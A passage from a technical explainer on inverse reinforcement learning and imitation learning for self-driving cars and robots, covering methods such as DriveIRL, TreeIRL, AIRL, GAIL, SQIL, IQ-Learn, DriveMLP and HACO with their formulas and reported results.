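*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applied the idea to a road network with about 200 million states. According to Rawat and Rust, the reward had 360 million parameters and the data covered 110 million trips. Planning over the whole map for every update was infeasible, so the researchers divided the world into regions and trained a reward for each. They also shortened the planning with an algorithm called Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), which considers many possible routes for a limited number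 of steps from the demonstrated path. Beyond that, it follows only the best route, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds with little computation.

The table gives the share of trips in a group of metropolitan areas for which each method's route exactly matched the one the traveler took:

| Method | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest predicted time | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Predicted time plus hand-designed penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
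| Maximum entropy, weighted sum of features | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Maximum entropy, richer reward | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| RHIP, richer reward | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The richer reward combines a neural network with separate values for individual road segments. Changing the form of the reward helped far more than changing the algorithm, so RHIP's main benefit is saving computation. Worldwide, the learned reward raised exact matches for cars from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. The reported gain for two-wheelers was 24.1%.

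Learning a reward has a practical advantage over cloning for route planning, because Google can calculate the reward of every road segment once, store it, and use a fast search to find the best route between any two places. A cloned policy would have to make a new prediction at every junction for every request.

These results show that the reward predicts routes, but they don't establish that it captures what travelers want. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so some of their choices may reflect earlier recommendations. The values for individual segments also work partly by memorizing roads, so they can't help with new ones.

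### A learned reward in Las Vegas traffic

Driving in traffic lacks a ready-made map of outcomes. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how the self-driving company Motional got around this. Their system, DriveIRL, generates 50 to 150 candidate paths for the next few seconds, removes those that fail a hand-written safety check, and carries out the one with the highest learned reward. For training, they used the maximum-entropy formula with a sum over just these candidates:

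$$P(\tau^*) = \frac{\exp r(\tau^*)}{\sum_{\tau}\exp r(\tau)}$$

Here $\tau^*$ is the candidate closest to what the human driver did. Training then amounts to choosing the right candidate from a list, so it needs no planner. The reward network has only about 88,700 parameters and was trained on 556 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas. The task was to keep a suitable speed and distance within a lane. The team left out recordings with lane changes, so DriveIRL couldn't have learned the weight in the earlier example.

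Without the safety check, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route on the Las Vegas Strip, and the safety driver took over twice because of undesired behavior. With the check, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the safety driver took over only where the rules required it. These distances are far too short to estimate a takeover rate.

DriveIRL's designers didn't have to write the reward weights, but they did have to choose the six features given to the network, including time to collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, and the maximum jerk along the path. When they removed time to collision, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.001 to 0.055. They also excluded possibly unsafe candidate paths before picking the one closest to the human's. Without this exclusion, the collision rate was 0.036. Part of DriveIRL's safety therefore comes from design decisions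 like those made when writing a reward by hand, but at a different stage.

Motional has since tested a successor, *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025), on more roads. It keeps the learned reward, now trained on 1,360 hours of driving, but replaces the candidate generator with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries sequences of actions in a simple model of traffic and spends more computation on those that have gone well so far. The search looks eight seconds ahead and can choose among five rates of change in acceleration at each half-second step.

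The search needs its own reward, which Tomov and colleagues wrote by hand. It penalizes jerk, acceleration, deviation from the speed limit, collisions and small gaps. Driving 10 m/s below the limit incurs a penalty of 1 point per step, or 16 points over eight seconds, while running into the car ahead at a speed difference of 5 m/s incurs at least 250. Over such a short horizon, the penalty for lost time can't outweigh the penalty for such a crash, whereas it could in the rewards that Knox and colleagues audited.

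The team then drove four planners on public roads in Las Vegas:

| Planner | Miles driven | Miles per safety takeover | Miles per report of jerky driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveIRL, no safety check | 64.3 | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| DriveIRL with safety check | 87.9 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| Tree search, hand-written reward only | 115.8 | 7.7 | 2.8 |
| TreeIRL | 268.4 | 17.9 | 13.4 |

The learned reward had the worst safety result when used alone. The planner that searched with a hand-written reward drove five times as far between takeovers, and the planner that combined the two drove further still. Comparing the last two rows gives the cleanest test of what the learned reward adds, because both planners used the same path-smoothing software. Each had about 15 takeovers, so if takeovers are independent, the true ratio of their distances between takeovers could be anywhere from just over 1 to nearly 5.

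The comfort results also depend on the measure used. People in the car reported jerky driving about a fifth as often with TreeIRL as with search alone, but the logged rate of sudden taps on the brake barely changed, with one every 1.11 miles instead of every 1.08. Tomov and colleagues also reran events in simulation and found that many takeovers across the tests hadn't prevented a collision. They argue that takeovers still reflect how safe the car feels to a passenger. All four planners controlled only speed along the center of a lane, and TreeIRL still needed a takeover about every 18 miles.

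### Different rewards for the same driving

A reward can predict every recorded choice and still be wrong elsewhere. Consider a driver who reaches a fork where the left turn leads to a clear road and the right turn to a traffic jam. The driver turns left, and two rewards explain why:

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left at the fork | 0 | 1 |
| Driving on the clear road | 1 | 0 |
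| Anything else | 0 | 0 |

Without discounting, turning left earns 1 point under either reward and turning right earns nothing. The rewards differ only by potential-based shaping, with a potential of 1 on the clear road and 0 everywhere else, so nobody can tell them apart from recordings made at this fork. If roadworks then swap the two destinations, a car with reward A turns right, toward the clear road, while a car with reward B still turns left, into the jam.

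The maximum-entropy model removes some of the ambiguity. A reward of zero makes every drive equally likely, so it no longer fits an expert who has preferences. The model also fixes the scale of the reward, but only by assuming how random the expert's choices are. It does not remove the ambiguity from shaping, because shaping changes the return of every drive from the same starting point by the same amount. Demonstrations also cannot reveal the reward for states that the car could not reach.

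Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, tries to separate the reward from the shaping. Like other adversarial imitation methods, it trains a policy against a classifier, but it gives the classifier a form that contains a reward:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,s')}{\exp f(s,s') + \pi(a\mid s)}, \qquad f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

After training, the user keeps $g$ as the reward and discards $h$, which acts as a potential. Because $g$ depends only on the state, it can't represent reward B, which is given for the action of turning left.

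If training succeeds completely, $f$ equals $r(s) + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, where $r$ is the expert's reward and $V$ is the value from the backward equations. Comparing the two expressions for $f$ suggests that $h$ equals $V$ and $g$ equals $r$, each up to a constant. The proof requires several conditions:

- The expert's reward depends only on the state. A penalty for jerking the wheel doesn't qualify unless the state includes the movement of the wheel.
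- Each action has a certain outcome.
- A chain links any two states, and each neighboring pair in the chain can follow directly from some common earlier state.
- The expert behaves as the maximum-entropy model assumes.

The leftover constant is harmless if all drives last equally long. If they don't, an extra 0.1 points per step rewards a car for taking longer.

Fu and colleagues tested transfer by moving the wall in a simulated maze and by disabling two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A new policy could learn from the state-only reward in the changed environments, but rewards that also depended on the action transferred poorly. Real traffic violates at least the proof's condition that outcomes are certain, so the proof gives a reason to try the method on a road car but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

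### Choosing where the expert drives

Another remedy is to record the expert under different conditions. If the same driver returns to the fork after the roadworks and turns right, that one recording rules out reward B. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) note in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can resolve the ambiguity. Dynamics are how the environment responds to actions, and a driving simulator could vary them by changing the condition of the road surface.

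Their method selects the dynamics under which the expert gives demonstrations. It first collects demonstrations under each available set of dynamics in turn, until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then searches for the dynamics under which the best policy depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, collects new demonstrations there, and updates the estimate. He and Dragan's method for hand-written rewards chose environments for a similar reason, but the designer had to write a new reward for each one.

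Villin and colleagues proved that, after the initial phase, the loss from using the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of rounds, however many sets of dynamics are available. In their experiments, the method needed as few as one-fifth as many demonstrations as the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward.

The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how random the expert is. An imperfect expert adds an error proportional to the expert's shortfall. For dynamics outside the available set, some error may remain no matter how many demonstrations the learner collects. For example, a driver who has never driven on ice can't reveal much about how to trade speed against skidding.

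### Learning from imperfect drivers

The maximum-entropy formula assigns higher reward to more frequent choices, even when they are bad ones. If 80% of recorded drivers cut in sharply, and the choice is otherwise like the lane change in the earlier example, the weight on cutting in is +1.39. More recordings of the same drivers make this estimate more certain but don't correct it.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the assumption about frequency with a limit on how bad each demonstrator can be. For demonstrator $k$, someone declares a number $\epsilon_k$, and the method keeps every reward $r$ that satisfies

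$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) - J_r(\pi_k) \le \epsilon_k$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under $r$. It then keeps only the rewards that satisfy this for all the demonstrators at once. The method can therefore allow for drivers who cut in by habit, without concluding that cutting in is best.

Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of possible rewards. Kim and colleagues proved that this set can come close to the one an ideal expert's demonstrations would leave, even if no demonstrator is close to ideal, as long as the demonstrators' faults rule out enough wrong rewards. They also constructed cases in which the error of their own method becomes as small as desired, while maximum entropy and a ranking-based method keep a fixed error.

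Choosing $\epsilon_k$ is difficult because it measures how far a driver falls short under the true reward, which the method is trying to find. If the declared number is too small, the method may throw out the true reward, and if it is too large, the demonstrations rule out very little. Even with correct numbers, a reward that is the same everywhere passes every test, so the method needs additional rules to exclude it. The experiments used a grid world and language-model fine-tuning, so it is unclear how well anyone could set these limits for drivers.

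### Checking a reward that nobody wrote

When engineers write a reward by hand, they can at least compare it with what they meant. A learned reward has no such reference, so the obvious test is how well it predicts demonstrations the learner hasn't used. This test can detect a reward that overfits its training data, but not the flaw in reward B, which predicts every trip through the fork correctly until the roads change.

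Engineers can also test the resulting policy. For DriveIRL, Phan-Minh and colleagues scored simulated drives for safety, comfort and progress, using measures that people had to define. Road tests depend on a safety driver's judgment. Engineers can't tell from either kind of test whether a fault lies in the reward or in the planner that maximizes it.

Two further checks test the reward more directly. One is to have people rank recorded drives and compare their ranking with the reward's, as the trajectory alignment coefficient does for hand-written rewards. The recordings should include drives that no expert would produce, because those are where plausible rewards differ. The other is to change the environment, find the best policy for the learned reward there, and see whether an expert would act the same way. Villin and colleagues could measure the exact loss from transfer because their problem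 defines that loss by the expert's true reward, which nobody has for a human driver.

### Robot rewards from a few demonstrations

Recent work in robotics often learns only a shaping reward and gets the goal from somewhere else, which avoids part of the problem. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, introduced FLORA, which needs five video demonstrations of a task such as opening a box. It works in four steps:

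1. Software tracks points on the gripper, the object and the target, and records how they move relative to each other.
2. A language model writes a short program that estimates progress from those movements.
3. An optimizer tunes the numbers in the program, such as thresholds, to fit the demonstrations.
4. The system uses the program as a potential, so that the robot's reward is the change in estimated progress plus a signal for success.

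Under plain potential-based shaping, a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment loses all the reward for its progress, so its return is about the same as that of a robot that never grasped the object. Xu and colleagues added milestones that preserve credit for partial progress, and they report a proof that this doesn't change the best policy.

The researchers tested FLORA on eight simulated tasks and on a real arm that inserted a peg, opened a box and unscrewed a bulb. It ranked policies better than reward models based on vision and language did, and it sped up learning. The same reward worked without retraining when the researchers changed the position, camera angle or object. These changes affect the program's input much less because it measures relative movement instead of pixels. But the guarantee about the best policy covers only success as the success signal defines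 it. If a sensor signals success when the box is only half open, FLORA will help the robot learn to open it halfway.

Cameras also miss much of what happens when a robot grips something. *TaRL* (Wu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) learns a reward from touch sensors on the robot's fingers. Its network uses the pattern of contact so far to estimate how much of the task is complete. The training target rises steadily from 0 to 1 during a successful demonstration and stays at 0 during a failed one.

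Adding this reward to a basic hand-written one raised success at threading a nut from 34% to 56% in simulation. On a real robot, success at picking up a cube rose from 37% to 97%. A reward learned from placing a box also helped a robot learn to place a can.

Each simulated task used 200 successful and 800 failed demonstrations, which is not a small number. The demonstrations came from policies already trained by reinforcement learning, so they depended on an earlier reward. Wu and colleagues also add the estimated progress to the reward at every step, instead of the change in progress. The resulting reward therefore lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping, and a robot could in principle collect reward by staying just short of the goal.

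The reward also can't measure the absolute amount of force, because the system divides every touch reading in a sequence by the largest one before the network processes them. This helps the reward carry over to new objects, but it can make a gentle grip and a crushing one look the same. The reward therefore couldn't be relied on to stop a robot from pressing as hard as the simulated care robot did.

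## Can a machine match an expert without a task reward?

A learned reward helps a car plan on roads that nobody has recorded. But if the aim is only to drive as the expert does, inferring a reward may be an unnecessary step, as Ho and Ermon argued in 2016. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because it runs reinforcement learning inside a loop, and it produces a reward, which doesn't by itself specify how the machine should act.

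They also proved that if a learner infers a maximum-entropy reward and then optimizes it, the resulting policy has an occupancy measure close to the expert's. A learner can therefore try to match the expert's occupancy measure directly, without inferring a reward.

An exact match is a poor target, however, because recordings contain a limited number of states. Almost every possible state has a recorded frequency of zero, so a car that reproduced the recorded frequencies exactly could never enter a state missing from the recordings. Practical methods need a looser measure of how far the learner's behavior is from the expert's.

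### GAIL: training against a classifier

Ho and Ermon's method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), uses a classifier as the measure. The classifier $D(s,a)$ is a neural network that estimates the probability that a step came from the learner and not from the expert. Training looks for a policy and a classifier that solve

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{D}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log D(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\left[\log(1-D(s,a))\right] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

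where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus for varied actions. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. The current policy drives, and the system records the states and actions.
2. The classifier takes a training step that raises $D$ on the learner's data and lowers it on the expert's.
3. The policy takes a small reinforcement learning step, with $-\log D(s,a)$ as its reward.

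For a given policy, the best possible classifier $D$ outputs $\rho_\pi/(\rho_\pi+\rho_E)$, where $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_E$ are the occupancy measures of the policy and the expert. Suppose the policy merges into short gaps three times as often as the expert. Then $D$ is 0.75 for those merges, and each one gets a reward of 0.29. If it merges into long gaps only a third as often as the expert, $D$ is 0.25 and each of those merges gets 1.39. The policy shifts toward long gaps until the frequencies match. Because the policy maximizes the sum of these rewards, it also learns actions that lead to expert-like states later, such as steering back into the lane, whereas cloning provides no incentive to learn them.

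When the match is complete, $D$ is 0.5 everywhere and every step earns 0.69. The reward no longer separates good driving from bad, so an engineer can't reuse it to train another car. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) notes that GAIL's learned rewards might not correspond to a true reward, even though they can be used to match the expert.

GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of practice. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control tasks, with recordings of about 50 steps each. On the harder tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid, it equaled the expert with every amount of data they tried, while cloning never got above 60%. On a simple reaching task, however, cloning needed fewer demonstrations. GAIL also needed about as much practice as training the experts on the true reward.

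Lu and colleagues tested an adversarial method related to GAIL on Waymo's driving recordings. Its failure rate varied less with scene difficulty than cloning's did, but both methods performed substantially worse in the hardest scenes.

One of GAIL's typical failures comes from how drives end. The reward $-\log D$ is always positive, and a drive that has ended earns nothing more, so the learner gains by prolonging the drive. This suits a walking robot, which shouldn't fall over, but a merging car whose drive ends at the exit can collect more reward by dawdling. *SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) compared this version with a corrected one on Breakout and Space Invaders, where each lost life ends an episode. The uncorrected version did better, so part of its apparent skill at imitation came from a hidden reward for staying alive.

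### SQIL: one point for the expert's steps, none for the learner's

GAIL's other weakness is its adversarial training, in which the policy's reward changes whenever the classifier does. Reddy and colleagues removed the classifier in soft Q imitation learning (SQIL). SQIL stores the expert's steps with a fixed reward of 1 and the learner's own steps with a reward of 0. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on equal numbers of both.

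SQIL trains a network $Q(s,a)$ that estimates the return from each action. Its loss is

$$\delta^2(\mathcal{D}_{\text{expert}}, 1) + \lambda\,\delta^2(\mathcal{D}_{\text{learner}}, 0)$$

$$\delta^2(\mathcal{D}, r) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(s,a,s')\in\mathcal{D}}\left(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma V(s')\right)^2$$

where $V(s') = \log\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s',a')$, as in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Each term measures how far $Q$ is from the step's reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

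The learner returns to familiar situations because the value of each state includes the value of the next one. If we ignore the bonus for varied choices, a state on the expert's path is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 points when $\gamma = 0.99$. A state ten steps from the path is worth $0.99^{10} \times 100$, or about 90, because the learner earns nothing on the way back. A state 50 steps away is worth about 61. If the car drifts off the road, the learner therefore earns more by returning it quickly, although no recording shows how to return.

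Reddy and colleagues tested this with the CarRacing game. The expert always started facing along the track. In one condition the learners started sideways, at 90 degrees to it:

| Method | Score, starting along the track | Score, starting sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −68 | −21 |
| Behavior cloning | 698 | −45 |
| GAIL | −66 | −97 |
| SQIL | 704 | 375 |
| Expert | 704 | 480 |

The cloned car tended to drive straight ahead into the grass, while SQIL's car turned tightly, crossed the grass and rejoined the track. SQIL had trained from the sideways position, so the result shows only that it can learn to recover from a start it has trained on. GAIL failed even from the easy start, probably because its classifier had to work from images.

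An experiment with a lunar lander game shows how much practice matters to SQIL. From an unfamiliar starting position, SQIL landed successfully 89% of the time. It succeeded 12% of the time when trained on the demonstrations alone, and 47% when it practiced with random actions instead of its own policy.

SQIL's typical failure occurs as the learner improves, because more expert-like steps then enter its memory with a reward of 0, which weakens the reward for imitating the expert. Sampling equal amounts of expert and learner data keeps the average reward for an expert-like step at 0.5 or more, but Reddy and colleagues still recommend stopping training once the loss reaches its minimum. They also had no proof that SQIL ends up with the expert's occupancy measure.

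### IQ-Learn: one function for the reward and the policy

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, found a way to avoid the contest and keep the theory. They started from the equation $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$ and solved it for the reward:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s')\right]$$

Any function $Q$ therefore implies a reward. It also implies the best policy for that reward, $\pi(a \mid s) = \exp(Q(s,a)-V(s))$. The learner needs to train only $Q$, and it does so by maximizing

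$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[r_Q(s,a) - \frac{r_Q(s,a)^2}{4\alpha}\right] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s_0)\right]$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $\alpha$ controls a penalty on large rewards. The last term is the average reward per step, including the entropy bonus, that the best policy for $r_Q$ would earn. The objective thus favors rewards under which the expert does well compared with the best available policy. In GAIL, the policy needs many training steps to catch up with each change in the classifier. Here the policy changes along with $Q$, at least when there are only a few possible actions. Steering can take any value, so a car would need a separate policy network to approximate the formula.

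IQ-Learn can also train on recordings alone. Along the expert's drives, the last term equals the average of $V(s) - \gamma V(s')$. Substituting this cancels the values of the next states and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\log\pi(a \mid s)\right] - \frac{1}{4\alpha}\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[r_Q(s,a)^2\right]$$

The first term is the behavior cloning objective. The second ties each action to its consequences, because $r_Q$ depends on the state that follows.

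Imitation can need very little data. Given a single demonstration of a simulated humanoid, IQ-Learn scored 5,227, while the expert scored 5,313 and GAIL scored 233. GAIL had matched its humanoid expert in Ho and Ermon's experiments, so the results evidently depend heavily on the amount of data and other details of the setup.

*LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) traced IQ-Learn's typical failures to unstable value estimates and to the way it handles the end of an episode. It showed that the version used in practice, which penalizes large rewards on both the expert's and the learner's steps, amounts to reinforcement learning with fixed rewards, much like SQIL. With suitable settings, these rewards are +1 for the expert's steps and −1 for the learner's. IQ-Learn gives the state after a crash a value of 0, so crashing can have a higher estimated value than continuing to lose a point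 per step. For this reason, IQ-Learn's agent often failed to reach the goal in a simple navigation task with a forbidden zone.

LS-IQ instead assigns a reward of −1 to every step after a crash, for a discounted total of −100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. With this change, the agent solved the task. LS-IQ also limits the range of the value estimates, and it can infer missing actions from consecutive states, which is useful for driving logs because they often lack actions. IQ-Learn performed poorly without action data. *RAPID* (2025) uses LS-IQ for fast camera-based drone flight, where many episodes end in collision or arrival.

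On a simulated hopping robot, the implied reward had a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward. But Garg and colleagues say that it depends on the dynamics of the environment, so it doesn't transfer easily. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes this to the penalty on large rewards, which picks one of the many rewards that differ only by shaping, without any evidence that it is the right one.

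### DriveMLP: rewarding closeness to a recorded drive

A simpler kind of imitation reward measures how far the car is from where the human was. DriveMLP, which Canevaro and colleagues presented in October 2026, starts each drive from a nuPlan recording and practices in replayed traffic. At each step the reward is

$$r_t = 0.7\exp\left(-\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{\delta_t}{\kappa_t+\epsilon}\right) + 0.3\exp\left(-\frac{1}{4}\left|v_t - v_t^{\text{human}}\right|\right)$$

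Here $\delta_t$ is the distance in meters between the car and the human's position at that moment, and $\kappa_t$ is how far the human moved during the step. Dividing by $\kappa_t$ allows larger errors at higher speeds. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when the human is stationary. The speeds $v_t$ are in meters per second.

The car earns 1 point for each step in which it matches the human perfectly. If it is one step's travel away from the human and 4 m/s too slow, it earns $0.7 \times 0.72 + 0.3 \times 0.37$, or about 0.61. The drive ends with a 1-point penalty if the car hits something, leaves the drivable area or goes more than twice as fast as the human.

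This reward compares positions and speeds, so it doesn't need the human's steering or pedal movements. Like DAgger, it gives the policy feedback in states the policy reached, but no expert has to label them. Unlike SQIL's rewards of 1 and 0, it also distinguishes a near miss from a large error.

Canevaro and colleagues also tried two other training methods on the small network they had used to compare cloning with trajectory matching. The full results on nuPlan's standard validation scenes are:

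| Training method | Replayed traffic | IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| AIRL, the adversarial method that separates reward from shaping | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning on safety rewards | 77.2 | 78.1 |
| Trajectory matching | 90.4 | 86.5 |

On nuPlan, AIRL needed two stabilizing techniques in its classifier and still scored below cloning in replayed traffic. On a much simpler highway simulator, it performed about as well as trajectory matching, though it took three times as many training steps. Its trouble on nuPlan therefore seems to come from scale.

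The researchers also trained DriveMLP on much smaller sets of recordings and report that its performance stayed strong. They argue that practice makes up for missing demonstrations, which is plausible because a policy can attempt the same recorded scene many times and make different mistakes each time. The full training set isn't small, however, with roughly 270,000 scenes of 15 seconds each, or about 1,100 hours.

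Training DriveMLP took 112 hours of GPU time on NVIDIA L4 chips, about 4.7 times as much as cloning the same network. The researchers estimate that this was between a third and a fifth of the computation used by Diffusion Planner, a larger imitation method that took about 240 hours on much faster A100 chips. DriveMLP's training relied on a simulator that they had rewritten to run more than 100 times faster than a standard setup.

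### How much does the comparison prove?

The 54-point gap between cloning and trajectory matching overstates the advantage over good cloned planners. Four of these, most of them with larger networks than DriveMLP's, score between 77 and 83 in IDM traffic. Canevaro and colleagues retrained adapted versions of three with trajectory matching:

| Planner | Original score, IDM traffic | With trajectory matching |
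|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 77.0 | 78.3 |
| PLUTO, without its rule-based refinement | 78.1 | 83.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 82.8 | 86.1 |
| Flow Planner | 83.3 | Not tested |

A more realistic estimate is that the method adds 1 to 5 points to a strong planner's score. The training method isn't the only cause of these gains, because the adapted versions also received data about the car's own motion and produced single actions instead of whole paths. In replayed traffic, DriveMLP and Flow Planner were practically tied at 90.4. On InterPlan, a set of harder scenes, DriveMLP scored 37 on the official test, about the same as Flow Planner and well below PLUTO's 49.

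Trajectory matching has a clearer advantage when something disturbs the car. With random errors added to the steering and acceleration, DriveMLP still scored above 82 in IDM traffic, while Diffusion Planner fell to nearly 40. Trajectory matching also allowed a very small network to drive well. A version with 112,000 parameters scored 82.2, close to the score of Diffusion Planner, which has 6 million.

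The comparison with AIRL may also be somewhat unfair. All the methods that practiced on nuPlan used a discount factor of 0.7, and trajectory matching did better with that value than with 0.6 or 0.8. AIRL might do better with a different one. Booth and colleagues found that a setting that works well with one reward can work poorly with another.

A deeper limitation is the replayed traffic. The reward depends on it, because once other drivers respond to the car, the human's recorded path may no longer be sensible to follow. But if a highway driver eased off to let the human merge, that driver eases off at the same moment in the replay, whatever the learning car does. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, warn that a car trained this way can learn to wait for a guaranteed gap instead of negotiating for one. They found that training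 with a mixture of replayed and responsive vehicles worked best.

DriveMLP's good score in IDM traffic shows that it can cope when other cars don't follow their recorded paths. The score doesn't show whether the policy can negotiate, because IDM cars, like recorded ones, don't make room for a merging car. In one of the failures that Canevaro and colleagues illustrate, a car doesn't get through an intersection while it is briefly clear.

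### The choices that remain

A skeptic could object that these methods only move the design work. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, supports part of this objection: once imitation means matching occupancy measures, the main design choice becomes how to measure the difference between them. DriveMLP's designers chose a distance scale, two weights, a penalty and three reasons to end a drive. Their own tests show which choices matter most:

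| Change to DriveMLP | Score in IDM traffic |
|---|---|
| None | 86.5 |
| Set both distance and speed scales to 1 and drop the weights | 85.9 |
| Halve the penalty for ending a drive | 85.6 |
| Remove the speed term | 84.9 |
| Double the penalty for ending a drive | 84.4 |
| Let drives continue after a collision | 79.1 |
| Let drives continue off the road | 78.7 |
| Replace the scaled distance with the raw distance | 47.6 |

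Canevaro and colleagues attribute the collapse in the last row to unstable training. The raw distance may also create a bad incentive, because it penalizes the car for every step it spends off the human's path. If the penalty for ending the drive is still only 1 point, a car two meters off the path loses more by driving one more step than by crashing.

The standard version's crash penalty is also questionable. If a human drives at a steady 15 m/s for 15 seconds and rewards come once per second, a car that follows perfectly for seven seconds and then crashes earns 7 − 1 = 6 points without discounting. A car that stays parked without being hit earns about 1.9. DriveMLP's reward therefore fails the same test Knox and colleagues applied to hand-written rewards. The trained car still scored 94.5 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions in IDM traffic, slightly more than Diffusion Planner's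 93.1.

The objection is right that "reward-free" methods still involve design choices, but these are easier to get right than the choices in a hand-written reward. Both of DriveMLP's terms are highest when the car does exactly what the human did, so changing their weights mostly changes how quickly the reward falls off around the human's path. In a hand-written reward, changing the weight on comfort or progress changes which drive scores highest. This difference probably explains why changing the weights barely affects DriveMLP.

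The designer also doesn't have to list exceptions. For example, Canevaro and colleagues note that a driver may have to leave the lane or brake harshly for an emergency vehicle. A formula that penalizes both needs a special case, but a recording of a driver who made way already contains the right behavior. By choosing to end drives on collisions, the designer adds information that good drivers' recordings mostly lack.

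The drawback is that the policy learns the recorded driver's habits, including bad ones, and every alternative counts as an error. For example, a car that merges one second earlier than the human at 25 m/s stays 25 meters ahead of the reference and is penalized even if its merge was just as good. CaRL, whose hand-written reward has no reference path, scored 90.6 in IDM traffic, although its reward shares several criteria with the benchmark.

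### Recorded motion as a reward for humanoids

DriveMLP's reward formula builds on DeepMimic, a 2018 method for animating simulated characters. The same kind of reward works well for humanoid robots, where the hard part is writing a formula for natural movement. A designer can instead record a person walking, convert the recording to the robot's proportions and reward the robot for following it.

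*HuMiT* (2026) uses a typical version:

$$r = w_1\exp(-x_1/\sigma_1^2) + w_2\exp(-x_2/\sigma_2^2) + \cdots$$

Each $x$ is an error, such as the difference between the robot's body positions and the reference. The matching $w$ is its weight, and $\sigma$ sets how much error the designer tolerates. The full reward also includes regularization penalties.

*MimicAll* (October 2026) used this approach to train one policy for 4,096 simulated bodies from 16 families of humanoid robots. Converting 64 motion recordings to each body gave about 262,000 reference motions for training. In tests on another motion collection, the policy tracked the reference for 30 seconds in 98.3% of attempts with bodies from training and 93.5% with new variants from the same families. *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, 2026) moved policies of this kind from simulation to a real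 Unitree G1 humanoid without further training, and the robot kept its balance when people disturbed it.

DriveMLP uses the human's path only to calculate the reward and drives without it afterwards. These motion-tracking policies still need a reference when they run, so a person or another program has to decide what the robot should do.

Tasks with objects also reintroduce some hand-written reward terms. *Workhorse* (2026) uses a style reward to keep the whole body's motion natural and a separate task reward to get the wrists into position. *SceneBot* (2026) rewards a robot for keeping contact with an object, but only for the first half second, because otherwise the robot might not let go.

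## Can human takeovers replace the reward?

DriveMLP's reward penalizes a good merge that differs from the recorded one, but a person watching the car could accept the merge. In takeover training, a person supervises the car as it practices and takes the wheel when it drives badly, and these takeovers replace the reward.

At each step of a takeover, the system records the state $s$, the human's action $a_h$, and the action $a_n$ that the policy would have taken. The record therefore contains a demonstration, $a_h$, and an example of what not to do, $a_n$. Steps without a takeover are weaker evidence, since they suggest only that the supervisor saw nothing worth correcting.

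Some earlier methods use only part of this record. Human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger, 2019), a version of DAgger in which the human decides when to step in, clones the human's corrections. Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR, 2020) also uses cloning but gives the takeovers extra weight. Neither method trains the policy to avoid the actions the human rejected.

### HACO: putting the human's action first

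Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, introduced a method called HACO that uses the whole record. It trains the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s,a) + \mathcal{H}(\pi) - Q^{\text{int}}(s,a)\right]$$

The first term, $Q$, is a proxy value function, a network used in place of the expected return when there is no reward. On takeover steps, training lowers $Q(s,a_n) - Q(s,a_h)$, which raises the value of the human's action $a_h$ relative to that of the rejected action $a_n$. The second term is an entropy bonus, as in GAIL, and the third estimates the future cost of takeovers.

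HACO charges that cost only on the first step of each takeover:

$$C(s,a_n) = 1 - \frac{a_n^\top a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

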